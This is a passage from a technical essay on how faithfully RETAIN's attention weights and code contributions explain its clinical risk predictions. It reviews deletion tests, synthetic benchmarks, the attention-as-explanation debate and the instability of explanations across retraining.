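Deletion can also understate a code's role when other codes carry the same information. Suppose a record has two identical visits with equal weights, and each contributes 1 to the log-odds. If we remove either visit, the other gets all the weight and contributes 2, so the log-odds stay the same. Deletion therefore gives both visits a score of zero, while ω and Shapley values give each of them 1. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* mentions a similar effect in language models, where the softmax redistributes attention and hides how much an input mattered.

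Experiments on transformers, a different kind of model, give some support for fixing the weights. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) studies gradient × input, which multiplies each input by its full derivative. It proves that the results generally don't add up to a transformer's output, because of an extra term that measures how the attention scores vary together with the inputs. RETAIN's α term has the same form. When the attention weights and a scaling factor elsewhere in the network were treated as constants, the results did add up to the output, and the explanations did better than the full gradient in most of the paper's tests of adding and removing inputs.

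The result isn't conclusive for RETAIN, where nearly all of the nonlinearity is in the networks that produce the weights. The method of Ali and colleagues also ignores an input's effect on the attention weights. Their experiments suggest that ignoring this effect can work better than using a derivative at a single point, but they don't compare holding the weights fixed in RETAIN with rerunning the model.

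Contributions are also very quick to compute, because they reuse numbers the model has already produced. RETAIN took 0.63 seconds to score the whole heart failure test set. Shapley values are far slower. A record with 54 visits and three codes at each has 162 entries, so the exact formula would need the log-odds for $2^{162}$ combinations. *A Practical Guide* estimates that, even with sampling, explaining predictions for 137,778 patients would take about 300 hours, or nearly eight seconds per patient.

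Computing time is a weak argument against deleting codes one at a time. At the speed Choi and colleagues report, 162 extra runs of the entire test set would take less than two minutes. A hospital could easily show each code's contribution alongside the change in risk when that code is removed.

### When will the two agree?

A code's contribution matches the effect of deleting it if α and β stay about the same without the code, or if their changes cancel out. Changes in α also matter little when all the visits have similar values of $q$, since dividing the weight differently then barely changes the total. Only β can cause a discrepancy for a patient with one visit, or in PredictPTB, which has no α.

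Training could bring the two numbers closer together. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, studied models of the form $\theta(x)^\top x$, in which a network computes the coefficients from the input. RETAIN has this form too, apart from the intercept. They warn that without further constraints such a model is "surely no more interpretable" than any other deep network, because its coefficients can change completely between similar inputs. Their solution adds a penalty to the training loss:

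$$\lambda\,\lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x) \rVert$$

The penalty is the gap between the full derivative and the coefficients. For RETAIN, this gap is exactly the α and β terms that ω leaves out. RETAIN is trained without such a penalty. A strong one would keep α and β nearly constant, which would make the model close to logistic regression, because it can use the order of visits and combinations of codes only by adjusting α and β. A small gap also guarantees that the coefficients match the model's response only for small changes in the input, and deleting a code is a large change.

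A code's contribution is least certain to match the change in risk after removal when the code is from the latest visit, because removing it can change every raw score and every β in the record. These codes also have some of the largest contributions in the published heart failure chart.

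## Do the highest-ranked entries matter when tested?

RETAIN ranked near the bottom in three studies that compared explanation methods on artificial data, where the researchers knew what the outcome depended on. But the predictions being explained apparently came from a different network, so the results are weak evidence about how well RETAIN's contributions explain its own predictions.

The studies tested faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, and an explanation can have one without the other. Suppose a model predicts heart failure mainly from how often a patient visits the clinic. An explanation that gives the most weight to the outpatient care code would be faithful, even though it would look odd. If it gave the most weight to valve disease instead, it would look convincing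 but misrepresent the model.

### Deletion tests

To run a deletion test on RETAIN, we would calculate how much each of a patient's codes contributes to the risk score, remove the codes that contribute most, run both networks again and measure how much the score changes. We would then do the same with an equal number of randomly chosen codes, because removing 30 of a patient's 160 codes will usually change the score, whichever codes they are.

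Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, uses two measures of this kind. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted probability after removing the top entries. Sufficiency is the fall after removing everything else:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\text{full record}) - p(\text{record without the top entries})$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\text{full record}) - p(\text{top entries only})$$

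Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk for a patient. The prediction falls to 12% without the three highest-ranked codes and to 26% with only those three. Comprehensiveness is then 18 percentage points and sufficiency is 4. A faithful ranking should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

Deleting codes one at a time can miss information that two visits share, because the other visit still contains it. Removing several codes together avoids this problem, so a ranking that puts both visits at the top will still pass a test that removes both.

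Removing a medical code is simple, since a zero already means that the code is absent. No blood pressure value means "absent", so researchers have to replace a reading with another value, such as the patient's previous or average reading. The replacement can disturb the prediction. Enguehard gives the example of a signal with regular spikes, where flattening one spike changes the signal's shape a lot and could make an unimportant spike look important. Deleting a code can also disturb the prediction, for example when a test removes a heart diagnosis but leaves the heart drugs.

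### Spikes and hidden states

Artificial data let researchers check an explanation against a known correct answer. In *What went wrong and when*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2020) generated three such datasets and compared eight methods, including RETAIN and their own new method, FIT.

The first dataset has three signals, each with a trend and occasional spikes. The outcome changes from 0 to 1 at the first spike in one signal, and spikes in the other two don't affect it. A recurrent network predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.99. Each method then scored every signal at every time step, and a perfect method would give the highest score to the spike that changed the outcome.

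In the second dataset, a hidden state switches between two values. The outcome depends on one signal in the first state and on another in the second. The third dataset is a more complex version of the second. In both, the answer key marks an entry as important only if it belongs to the right signal at the moment the state changes.

The table shows each method's AUC, which here is the probability that an important entry gets a higher score than an unimportant one.

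| Method | Spikes | Two states | Complex states |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.968 | 0.798 | 0.720 |
| Feature occlusion | 0.943 | 0.538 | 0.509 |
| Augmented occlusion | 0.942 | 0.554 | 0.590 |
| Deep-Lift | 0.941 | 0.550 | 0.523 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.933 | 0.486 | 0.506 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.926 | 0.565 | 0.545 |
| LIME | 0.926 | 0.482 | 0.529 |
| RETAIN | 0.249 | 0.510 | 0.521 |

The two occlusion methods replace a value with a random one and measure how much the prediction changes. Deep-Lift, Gradient SHAP and integrated gradients work backward through the network from its output. LIME fits a simple linear model around a single prediction.

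On the spike data, RETAIN ranked an irrelevant entry above the decisive spike about three times out of four. This is much worse than random scores, which would do so about half the time (an AUC of about 0.5). Tonekaboni and colleagues also ran a deletion test, replacing the top entries with the previous values of the same signals. The network's AUC fell by only 0.001 with RETAIN's ranking, compared with 0.323 for FIT and 0.375 for integrated gradients.

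RETAIN's scores should have picked out the spike, because any model that predicts this outcome accurately has to use it. RETAIN may never have learned the task, or it may have learned it but used the spike to change α and β, so that the effect appeared under other entries. The scores may also have had the wrong sign, since reversing the ranking would change the AUC from 0.249 to 0.751. Tonekaboni and colleagues don't report RETAIN's accuracy beside these results, although it would have helped to separate these explanations. The AUC also varied widely, with a reported spread of ±0.168.

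A method can have a high AUC on this task even if its top-ranked entries are irrelevant. If one entry out of 300 matters and a method ranks it 20th, the AUC is 0.94, although 19 irrelevant entries rank above it. LIME, for example, had an AUC of 0.926, but deleting its top entries lowered the network's AUC by only 0.003, which is about as poor as RETAIN's result on the deletion test.

RETAIN was close to chance with two states, but so were six of the other seven methods. The answer key favors FIT, which scores a measurement by how much of the latest change in the prediction it accounts for. Tonekaboni and colleagues write that attention and gradient methods can find the right signal but keep marking it as important after the state has changed.

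That explains only part of the result. A method that always scored the right signal above the other two, but couldn't detect when the state changed, would rank the important entry above the two-thirds of entries that belong to the wrong signals and, on average, above half of the rest. Its AUC would be about 0.83. RETAIN's is far lower, at 0.510, so it can't have consistently scored the right signal highest.

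FIT focuses on the latest change, so it can overlook earlier inputs that also matter. A NeurIPS reviewer of *What went wrong and when* (2020) gave the example of a model whose prediction changes only if an input equals 1 at two consecutive steps. FIT would give all the importance to the second step and none to the first. The reviewer added that RETAIN and several other methods don't have this limitation. It would be serious for medical records, where an old diagnosis can change what a new drug means.

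### Two sets of results for nearly the same test

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, repeated the two-state test but changed which entries counted as important. They pointed out that the outcome depends on exactly one signal at every time step, not only when the state changes, so one-third of all entries are important. They generated 1,000 series of 200 steps each, trained a GRU with 200 units on 800 of them, and tested the explanations on the other 200.

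They rescaled each method's scores to run from 0 to 1 and then applied a threshold $\tau$, counting every entry at or above it as selected. Precision $P(\tau)$ is the share of selected entries that are important, and recall $R(\tau)$ is the share of important entries that the method selected. The final measures average these over all thresholds:

$$\text{precision area} = \int_0^1 P(\tau)\,d\tau, \qquad \text{recall area} = \int_0^1 R(\tau)\,d\tau$$

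RETAIN had a precision area of 0.42, the lowest of the nine methods, and a recall area of 0.51, the fifth highest. This is only slightly better than random scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, which would have a precision area of 0.33 and a recall area of 0.50.

Enguehard later ran nearly the same experiment and got very different numbers. In a footnote, Enguehard attributes some of the differences to problems in the earlier study's software. The table compares the methods that appear in both studies, leaving out augmented occlusion and Gradient SHAP. Dynamask is the method Crabbé and van der Schaar introduced.

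| Method | Precision area, 2021 | Precision area, 2023 | Recall area, 2021 | Recall area, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.88 | 0.711 | 0.70 | 0.763 |
| Feature occlusion | 0.63 | 0.866 | 0.45 | 0.393 |
| Deep-Lift | 0.57 | 0.920 | 0.20 | 0.454 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.918 | 0.78 | 0.454 |
| LIME | 0.49 | 0.932 | 0.50 | 0.438 |
| FIT | 0.44 | 0.421 | 0.60 | 0.549 |
| RETAIN | 0.42 | 0.645 | 0.51 | 0.334 |

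RETAIN's precision area rose from 0.42 to 0.645 between the two studies. The higher value is well above chance, so its scores contain information about which signal matters. But most of the other methods improved more, and RETAIN still ranked above only FIT. Its recall area was the lowest of all ten methods in the 2023 study. LIME's precision area nearly doubled between the two studies, which is a reason to be cautious about the ranking of methods in either one. FIT, which performed clearly best in 2020, has one of the two lowest precision areas in both later studies, where the answer key no longer singles out moments of change.

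Recall area is also a poor measure of how well a method ranks the entries. An important entry counts as selected at every threshold up to its score, so the recall area is the average rescaled score of the important entries. Suppose five entries have scores of 10, 2, 2, 0 and 0, and the first three are important. The ranking is perfect and the precision area is 1. But rescaling turns the scores into 1, 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0, so the recall area is only 0.47.

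This happened in another experiment by Crabbé and van der Schaar, who replaced the trained network with a known formula so that they knew exactly which inputs mattered. Feature occlusion had a precision area of 1.00 and a recall area of 0.14. RETAIN's recall area of 0.334 may therefore mean only that a few of its scores were much larger than the rest, so its precision area is more informative.

### The answer key and the network

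An answer key describes how the researchers generated the outcomes, which isn't necessarily how a network predicts them. In the two-state data, the second signal averages 1.6 in one state and −0.4 in the other, and the third averages 0.5 and −1.5. The state isn't given as an input, so the network has to infer it from the signals. It can use the second signal to infer whether the third is relevant. A faithful explanation would then give both signals some importance, but only one of them is correct according to the answer key.

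This affects every method in the comparison, but RETAIN probably had a further disadvantage. Its scores come from α, β and the embeddings, which a plain GRU doesn't have. Crabbé and van der Schaar wanted to explain a GRU with a single hidden layer, and so did Enguehard. To get any scores from RETAIN, they would have had to train a separate RETAIN model on the same data and treat its explanation as an explanation of the GRU.

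Enguehard's software library, time_interpret, supports the conclusion that RETAIN's attributions don't depend on how the network being explained works, though none of the three papers says this directly. The library's *Attribution Models* lists RETAIN as a network in its own right, alongside other models that the explanation methods need. Its *Attribution Methods* requires the network being explained as an input for FIT but makes it optional for RETAIN, so RETAIN can run without it.

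The 2020 paper may once have had an explanation. In its table of results for the spike data, RETAIN's name is marked with a 2 for a footnote that doesn't exist. Two of the four NeurIPS reviewers noticed this, but the footnote is still missing from the published version. The text says only that the predictions came from a recurrent network and that RETAIN provides importance "by learning dual attention scores (over time and features)".

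Separate training matters because two accurate models can rely on different inputs. Suppose heart rate and blood pressure rise and fall together. A GRU learns to use heart rate, and RETAIN learns to use blood pressure. RETAIN's explanation correctly gives blood pressure the largest contribution, but RETAIN fails the test because deleting blood pressure doesn't change the GRU's prediction.

RETAIN's precision area had the largest spread of any method in both the 2021 and 2023 studies, at 0.03 and 0.088. Training another network for each run may help explain this, because it adds a source of variation that methods applied directly to the GRU don't have.

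### Which RETAIN score did the studies use?

The papers also don't make clear which of RETAIN's numbers they scored. Crabbé and van der Schaar refer to "attention weights", which could mean α, β or some combination. None of the papers mentions the contribution ω by name.

The two later studies cannot have used α alone to score the signals. α gives all three signals at a time step the same score, so any threshold would select all of them or none. With α alone, the precision area would be 0.33 because exactly one of the three is important. RETAIN's was 0.42 in one study and 0.645 in the other, so the scores must have differed between signals.

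β alone is also unlikely, because its entries don't belong to particular signals. This makes ω, or something close to it, the most natural candidate, but the researchers may have left out the output weights or ignored the signs. Without the output weights, the score could be large for an input whose effects on different coordinates cancel out.

### What happens to negative contributions?

If the studies did use ω, the rescaling in the 2021 study could have penalized RETAIN for being right. The published formula subtracts the lowest score and divides by the highest, which gives values above 1 if the lowest score is negative. The rescaled scores have to lie between 0 and 1, so the intended divisor was presumably the range:

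$$m = \frac{r - r_{min}}{r_{max} - r_{min}}$$

Suppose a patient's contributions are 1.60 for dysrhythmia, 0.56 for valve disease, −0.02 for a skin disorder and −1.60 for a protective drug. Rescaling them by their range to run from 0 to 1 gives 1, 0.68, 0.49 and 0. The drug has as large an effect as dysrhythmia, but it now ranks last in importance, below the skin disorder. Taking absolute values first would rank it level with dysrhythmia, but the published formula doesn't do this.

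In the two-state data, this would affect many of the important entries. When the outcome depends on the third signal, the outcome's log-odds equal that signal's value, which averages −1.5 and is negative about 95% of the time. Exact contributions would therefore usually be negative for the important signal and zero for the other two, so the two irrelevant signals would score higher after rescaling.

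The same would apply to integrated gradients and other methods with signed scores, unless the researchers removed the signs first. Crabbé and van der Schaar also observe that many of RETAIN's rescaled scores show no clear contrast between inputs. Signed contributions could produce this pattern, because the formula moves scores near zero toward the middle of the scale.

Deletion tests can also mislead when they remove inputs with positive and negative effects together, because the effects can cancel. *TIMING* (2025), a study of explanations for time-series models, addresses this problem. In the example, a ranking by size puts dysrhythmia and the drug at the top. With the weights fixed, removing both changes the log-odds by −1.60 + 1.60 = 0, so the top-ranked inputs appear to have no effect even though the ranking is correct. A method that picked dysrhythmia and valve disease would move the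 log-odds by 2.16 and seem better, although it missed the drug, which has one of the two largest effects.

*TIMING* proposes removing the inputs one after another and adding up the size of each change, regardless of direction. Dysrhythmia and the drug would then score 1.60 + 1.60 = 3.20, compared with 2.16 for dysrhythmia and valve disease. On this kind of measure, ordinary integrated gradients outperformed newer methods that had beaten it on the usual tests.

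For a contribution chart, testing positive and negative contributions separately would be at least as useful. Removing the codes with the largest positive contributions should lower the predicted risk, and removing those with the largest negative ones should raise it. This would check the direction of the contributions, which many competing methods don't try to show. Enguehard acknowledges that methods based on replacing inputs, including his own, can find an important measurement but not whether it raises or lowers the prediction.

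### Deletion tests on intensive care data

All three studies also tested explanations on MIMIC-III, where the models predicted death from vital signs and laboratory results from 48 hours of intensive care. The correct explanations are not known for real patients, so the researchers deleted entries and checked how the predictions changed.

Tonekaboni and colleagues removed the 50 highest-ranked measurements from each patient's record, again by carrying forward the previous values. The network's AUC fell by 0.032 with RETAIN's ranking, the smallest drop of any method, compared with 0.133 with FIT's and between 0.056 and 0.095 with the others. RETAIN's ranking also produced the smallest drop, 0.020, when they removed the top 5% of measurements. The difference between RETAIN and some of the other methods is uncertain, though, because the reported spread in the 50-measurement test was ±0.019 for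 RETAIN and ±0.014 for integrated gradients.

Enguehard's version of this test shows how little it can reveal. He took the 20% of each patient's measurements that a method ranked highest and replaced them with the patient's averages. With RETAIN's ranking, 98.9% of the predictions stayed on the same side of 50%. The figure was between 98.7% and 99.6% for the seven other existing methods and 98.1% for his new method.

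RETAIN had the worst comprehensiveness, at −0.0038, so the network became very slightly more confident after losing the supposedly most important measurements. But the other existing methods all scored between −0.0022 and 0.0005, so removing the measurements they ranked highest didn't change the predictions much either. Enguehard suggests that many measurements hardly vary over 48 hours, so replacing them with the patient's average changes them little. Replacing the measurements with zeros, which stand for the average over all patients, changed more predictions. RETAIN's figure was then 97.1%, in the middle of the existing methods, and the new method's was 94.3%.

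Timing may account for part of RETAIN's poor result. Enguehard found that hiding the earliest measurements had little effect on the GRU, while hiding the last 12 hours changed every prediction of death to survival. Crabbé and van der Schaar likewise found that their method selected mostly late measurements, and attribute this to the short memory of recurrent networks. A ranking that put the latest hours first would therefore probably do well on this test, even if it used no information about the patient.

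RETAIN's weighted sum includes every hour directly, so a RETAIN model trained on the same patients may use early measurements that are mostly lost from the GRU's hidden state. RETAIN's ranking would then score poorly when tested on the GRU, even if it accurately described RETAIN.

Enguehard also checked his method's results against medical studies. The measurements with the largest average importance were the anion gap (a measure of acid in the blood), bicarbonate, platelet count, systolic blood pressure and breathing rate. Most of these have well-documented links to death in hospital, although the evidence on the anion gap is mixed. This agreement with medical studies is evidence that the results are plausible, but only the deletion results bear on faithfulness.

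### From dense signals to medical codes

Even a fair test on these data might not predict how RETAIN performs on medical codes. The artificial datasets have three signals with a value at every step, and the intensive care data have about 30 inputs for each hour, while a typical visit in the heart failure data has three codes out of 615, so the other 612 entries are zero.

A signal whose value is 0 has a contribution of zero, but the answer key can still list it as important. Codes avoid this problem because a code that is present always has the value 1. But codes often occur together, as diagnoses and their usual drugs do, which makes it harder to tell which of them a model relies on.

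The tasks also differ. The two-state test requires a new prediction at each of 200 steps, usually based on the current signals. RETAIN's heart failure model makes one prediction from the whole record, and the order and combination of visits matter more.

In their 2026 benchmark, *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan and colleagues compared explanation methods on several models using hospital records from MIMIC-IV. Attention weights combined with their gradients beat integrated gradients in four of six combinations of model and prediction task. The attention weights came from the models that made the predictions, so the comparison avoids the main problem with the earlier studies.

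Four wins out of six is a small lead. If the two methods were equally good and the six results were independent, a given method would have a 34% chance of winning at least four times. But the result does show that attention can compete with a much slower method when combined with gradients, which add the missing information about how each weight affects the output.

This gives some indirect support to RETAIN's visit contributions, which are also attention weights multiplied by their gradients. It doesn't cover how RETAIN divides each visit's contribution among its codes, and Fan and colleagues did not test ω.

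A direct test would be easy to run. It would take RETAIN's own predictions on records of codes, remove the codes with the largest contributions (ω) and run both networks again. It would then repeat the deletion with codes ranked by integrated gradients, by α and at random. At RETAIN's speed, testing the four rankings at 20 levels of deletion on the heart failure test set would take less than a minute, not counting the calculation of integrated gradients. If removing the top codes by ω changed the predicted risk no more than removing random ones, even sensible-looking contribution charts would be a poor guide to what the model relies on.

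## Could different weights give the same risk score?

A deletion test changes a patient's record without using the attention weights. We can also keep the record and change the weights by hand. For most patients, many different sets of weights would give the same risk score. For the invented patient with visits in March, June and November, α values of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67 led to a risk of 22%. If β and the embeddings stay the same, α values of 0, 0.26 and 0.74 or of 0.37, 0 and 0.63 also give 22%. Read as an explanation, the first alternative would make the March visit irrelevant, while the second would give it more than a third of the weight. Since 2019, researchers have disagreed about whether such alternatives make attention weights useless as explanations.

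### The case against attention weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. One of their examples is a film review that a network judged to have a 1% chance of being positive, with much of the weight on the word "waste". Moving the weight to other words, mainly "was", left the probability at 1%, though the two words can't both be the main reason for the prediction.

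Two of their tasks used hospital discharge notes from MIMIC, each about 2,000 words. In one task, the network predicted whether the hospital had coded the patient as having diabetes, and in the other it classified anemia as acute or chronic. The network was an LSTM that read each note in both directions, with attention over its hidden states.

Jain and Wallace compared how attention weights and gradients ranked the words, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ was between 0.38 and 0.47 on the diabetes and anemia tasks. A τ of 0.42 means that the two measures put about 71% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement was similar, from 0.38 to 0.44, when they compared attention with the change in the prediction after deleting each word in turn. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple projection of each word's embedding,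 the agreement with gradients rose to 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anemia.

They then changed the weights in two ways. In the shuffling test, they randomly reassigned a note's weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. In the adversarial test, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value. They measured the difference between two sets of weights on a scale from 0, for identical weights, to about 0.69, for weights on entirely different words.

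The diabetes results differed by predicted class. When the network classified a note as diabetic, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found only weights fairly close to the originals. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are strong evidence of diabetes, so the prediction falls if those words lose their weight. For the other notes, very different weights gave the same prediction. This is less surprising, because if no word indicates diabetes, it hardly matters which words get the weight. Jain and Wallace call the diabetic notes an exception to the general pattern in their data. They discuss the anemia results in less detail, and the clearest figures for that task come from a reply to their paper.

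### Weights belong to a model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients but not the tests with altered weights. A network learns its attention weights together with the layers that use them, but Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the rest of the network and searched for new ones separately for each note, so no trained network had produced the alternatives. Since a note has about 2,000 weights and the prediction is one number, one would expect other combinations that give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

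They proposed a stricter test, which trains a second network to imitate the first one's predictions with different weights. For each note, it minimizes

$$\text{difference in prediction} - \lambda \times \text{difference in weights}$$

A larger λ pushes the weights further apart. The same network has to work for every note, so it can't use a separate method for each.

They also fed each set of weights to a much simpler model that processes each word in isolation. If the weights carry information about which words matter, they should help this model too. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, with the distance from the original weights in brackets.

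| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 |
| Imitator, moderate λ | 0.775 (0.409) | 0.942 (0.481) |
| Imitator, λ = 0.001 | 0.690 (0.646) | 0.938 (0.576) |
| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Simple model, LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 |
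| Simple model, imitator's weights (λ = 0.001) | 0.503 | 0.932 |

For diabetes, the results support Wiegreffe and Pinter. Moderately different weights did not worsen the imitator's performance, but very different ones made it perform worse than an LSTM with equal weights. The simple model also performed poorly when given those very different weights. It performed better with the LSTM's own weights than with weights it learned itself.

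The anemia results support Jain and Wallace better. An imitator with very different weights matched the original's F1 score, and its weights were just as useful to the simple model. The distance between the two sets of weights was 0.58 on a scale that ends at 0.69, which is large, though Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that it was smaller than on their other tasks. Two coherent networks can therefore predict anemia equally well even though their weights would lead a reader to quite different conclusions about which words mattered.

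Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that we need to know how much the weights vary between ordinary training runs before we call any alternative weights unusual. They trained the original network from eight random starting points. For notes without diabetes, the weights varied a lot from run to run, so the adversarial weights for those notes looked less remarkable. This answers the objection that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights were abnormal, but if retraining alone can move most of the weight to other words, a single run's weights are a weak explanation for those notes.

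### Predicting outcomes from clinical notes

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the original tests on problems closer to RETAIN's. In three tasks, models used MIMIC-III notes to predict readmission within 30 days, death within a year, and which of 25 conditions a patient had. In two others, they used the records of 7,174 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital to predict readmission for complications after hip or knee surgery.

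They also replaced the learned attention weights in the trained LSTM with weights from a logistic regression on word counts, giving more weight to words with larger absolute coefficients. The table shows the agreement between learned weights and gradients (τ), as a range where the two outcomes differed, and the LSTM's AUC before and after the replacement.

| Task | τ, LSTM | τ, simple projection | AUC, learned weights | AUC, replaced weights |
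|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.37–0.38 | 0.64–0.65 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Death within a year | 0.33–0.35 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Knee surgery | 0.38–0.49 | 0.60–0.65 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Hip surgery | 0.24–0.33 | 0.55–0.59 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 25 conditions | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Agreement was weak over recurrent states, from 0.24 to 0.49, and stronger over simple projections, from 0.55 to 0.89. Replacing the learned weights with new ones, which often differed considerably, lowered the AUC by at most 0.05 and slightly raised it for knee surgery.

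Without attention, the LSTM's AUC was 0.08 to 0.13 lower. The network seems to need some way to emphasize informative words, but several different emphases work about equally well.

Most predictions stayed the same when the shuffling and adversarial tests changed the weights. This held for every type of network, including the simple projections, and is the most important result for RETAIN. So plain vectors don't make the weights unique, although they do bring them closer to the gradients.

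### What carries over to RETAIN

These studies tested weights like α on text, with one positive number per word. None tested RETAIN or its contributions, so we have to infer which findings should apply to them.

The agreement is probably weak over recurrent states because those states mix inputs, as Jain and Wallace also suggest. RETAIN's visit embeddings don't mix visits, just as the simple projections don't mix words. But with the projections, a word's raw score depends only on that word, while a visit's raw score in RETAIN also depends on later visits. The figures of 0.55 to 0.89 therefore don't carry over to RETAIN's α.

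ω fares differently in the comparison with gradients, because it would pass automatically. Jain and Wallace computed each gradient while holding the attention weights fixed. In RETAIN, that gradient is the contribution itself for any code that is present, so perfect agreement would tell us nothing about ω.

The problem affects ω as well as α, because different weights can change a visit's contribution without changing the risk score. With α values of 0, 0.26 and 0.74, the March visit contributes nothing to the invented patient's log-odds and the November visit contributes 1.24. With values of 0.37, 0 and 0.63, March contributes 0.18 and November 1.06. The total is the same, but the chart shows a contribution from March only in the second case.

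How much the weights can change without changing the risk score depends on the record. November's α has to stay between 0.63 and 0.74 to keep the risk at 22%, because November's codes raise the log-odds far more per unit of weight than the other visits' codes do. Exchanging the weights of June and November would cut the risk to about 10%. The same was true of the diabetic notes, where a few decisive words had to keep their weight. The weights could vary much more for a patient with 54 similar visits. β adds further freedom, since 54 visits with 128 coordinates each have 6,912 coordinate weights, all contributing to one score.

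Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too. A contribution chart describes the weights that RETAIN computed, and that description isn't false just because other weights could give the same risk score. Those other weights matter if training could have produced them.

Training can produce accurate models with misleading weights. Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, built artificial inputs with nine segments, only one of which determined the correct class. As in RETAIN, the weights multiplied plain inputs, and their weighted sum went into a linear layer. In one experiment with three classes, the trained model classified every input correctly but gave the decisive segment the largest weight only about 67% of the time. For one class, it put most of the weight on background segments and learned to recognize the class from them. Training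 failed to find an existing linear solution with the right weights.

### How correlated codes trade credit

Codes that usually occur together give training another way to produce different charts. Suppose that dysrhythmia and valve disease always appear at the same visits. We can then add any vector $d$ to one embedding and subtract it from the other:

$$u_1' = u_1 + d, \qquad u_2' = u_2 - d$$

The sum of the two embeddings doesn't change, so the visit embeddings, α, β and risk scores all stay the same. But at each visit, the amount $\alpha_j\, w^\top(\beta_j \odot d)$ moves from one code's contribution to the other's.

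In the earlier worked example, dysrhythmia has the embedding (1.0, 0.4) and contributes 1.60, while valve disease has (0.5, −0.4) and contributes 0.56. Subtracting (0.5, 0) from the dysrhythmia embedding and adding it to the valve disease embedding changes their contributions to 0.88 and 1.28. The patient's risk is still 29.7%, but valve disease now contributes the most.

If two codes always occur together, the prediction errors push both embeddings in the same direction by the same amount at each training step, so any difference between them comes from their random starting values. RETAIN's penalty on large parameters gradually shrinks that difference. The two codes should therefore get about equal credit after long training, but after short training the split still depends partly on the starting values.

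Real codes sometimes occur apart, and those visits provide evidence of how much each code contributes to the risk score. If 1,000 patients have both codes and ten have only one, the estimate of each code's separate contribution depends mostly on those ten. The data therefore support the sum of the two contributions much better than either one alone.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a general limit on rankings of correlated inputs. If one good model relies more on input A and another relies more on input B, no ranking can match every model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair in order. A single ranking for all good models would contradict one of them if it put either input first, and would be incomplete if it left the two tied.

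If two inputs are fully interchangeable, retraining the model reverses their order of importance half the time. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the importance scores of at least 25 models reduced reversals to below 1%, but left interchangeable inputs tied.

The theorem is about an input's overall importance in a model, but the same reasoning applies to one patient's contributions. A RETAIN chart matches one model and ranks all the codes, so its ranking isn't guaranteed to stay the same after retraining. However, dysrhythmia and valve disease aren't interchangeable, and only experiments can show how often retraining would change their order.

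### What repeated training runs show

Experiments on health records have mostly measured whether risk scores stay the same when a model is retrained. In *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022) used coded records from Stanford to predict emergency admissions within 30 days. They trained a feedforward network ten times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and compared the resulting patient rankings.

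For heart failure admissions, the average τ between two runs was 0.885, compared with 0.987 for logistic regression. For diabetes admissions, it was only 0.588, so two runs ordered roughly one in five pairs of patients differently. Diabetes was also the rarest outcome, with 701 positive examples among five million. Logistic regression was more stable on three of the four tasks, but not on chronic lung disease.

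Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, retrained several models 100 times. In a simulation with 500 training patients, they examined predictions for people whose true risk was between 40% and 50%. When only the random seed of a two-layer neural network changed, the middle 95% of a person's predictions spanned 13.7 percentage points. Logistic regression with a deterministic training method gave the same prediction every time. The models' average accuracy was similar, so the usual performance measures would not have revealed this difference in stability.

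Unstable scores would make RETAIN's contributions unstable too, because the contributions and the intercept add up to the log-odds. A spread of 13.7 percentage points around a risk of 45% is a change of about 0.56 in the log-odds, so the sum must change by that amount. But contributions can also change while every score stays the same, as the exchange between dysrhythmia and valve disease shows.

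Some explanation tools add their own instability. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) examines a tool that learns to split a clinical model's internal vectors into separate features. At the model's sixth layer, only 21% of the features matched across three random seeds. Computing RETAIN's contributions requires no additional training, so any variation in them comes from RETAIN itself.

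### Uncertainty within one model

Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty-Aware Attention for Reliable Interpretation and Prediction*, extended RETAIN to show how certain it is about its weights. Where RETAIN computes one raw score for a visit, their model computes a mean and a standard deviation from the patient's record and draws the score at random:

$$e_j \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_j(x),\, \sigma_j^2(x)\big)$$

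It does the same for the numbers that the tanh turns into β, and it randomly switches off parts of the recurrent networks. Repeating the calculation gives a range of values for every contribution.

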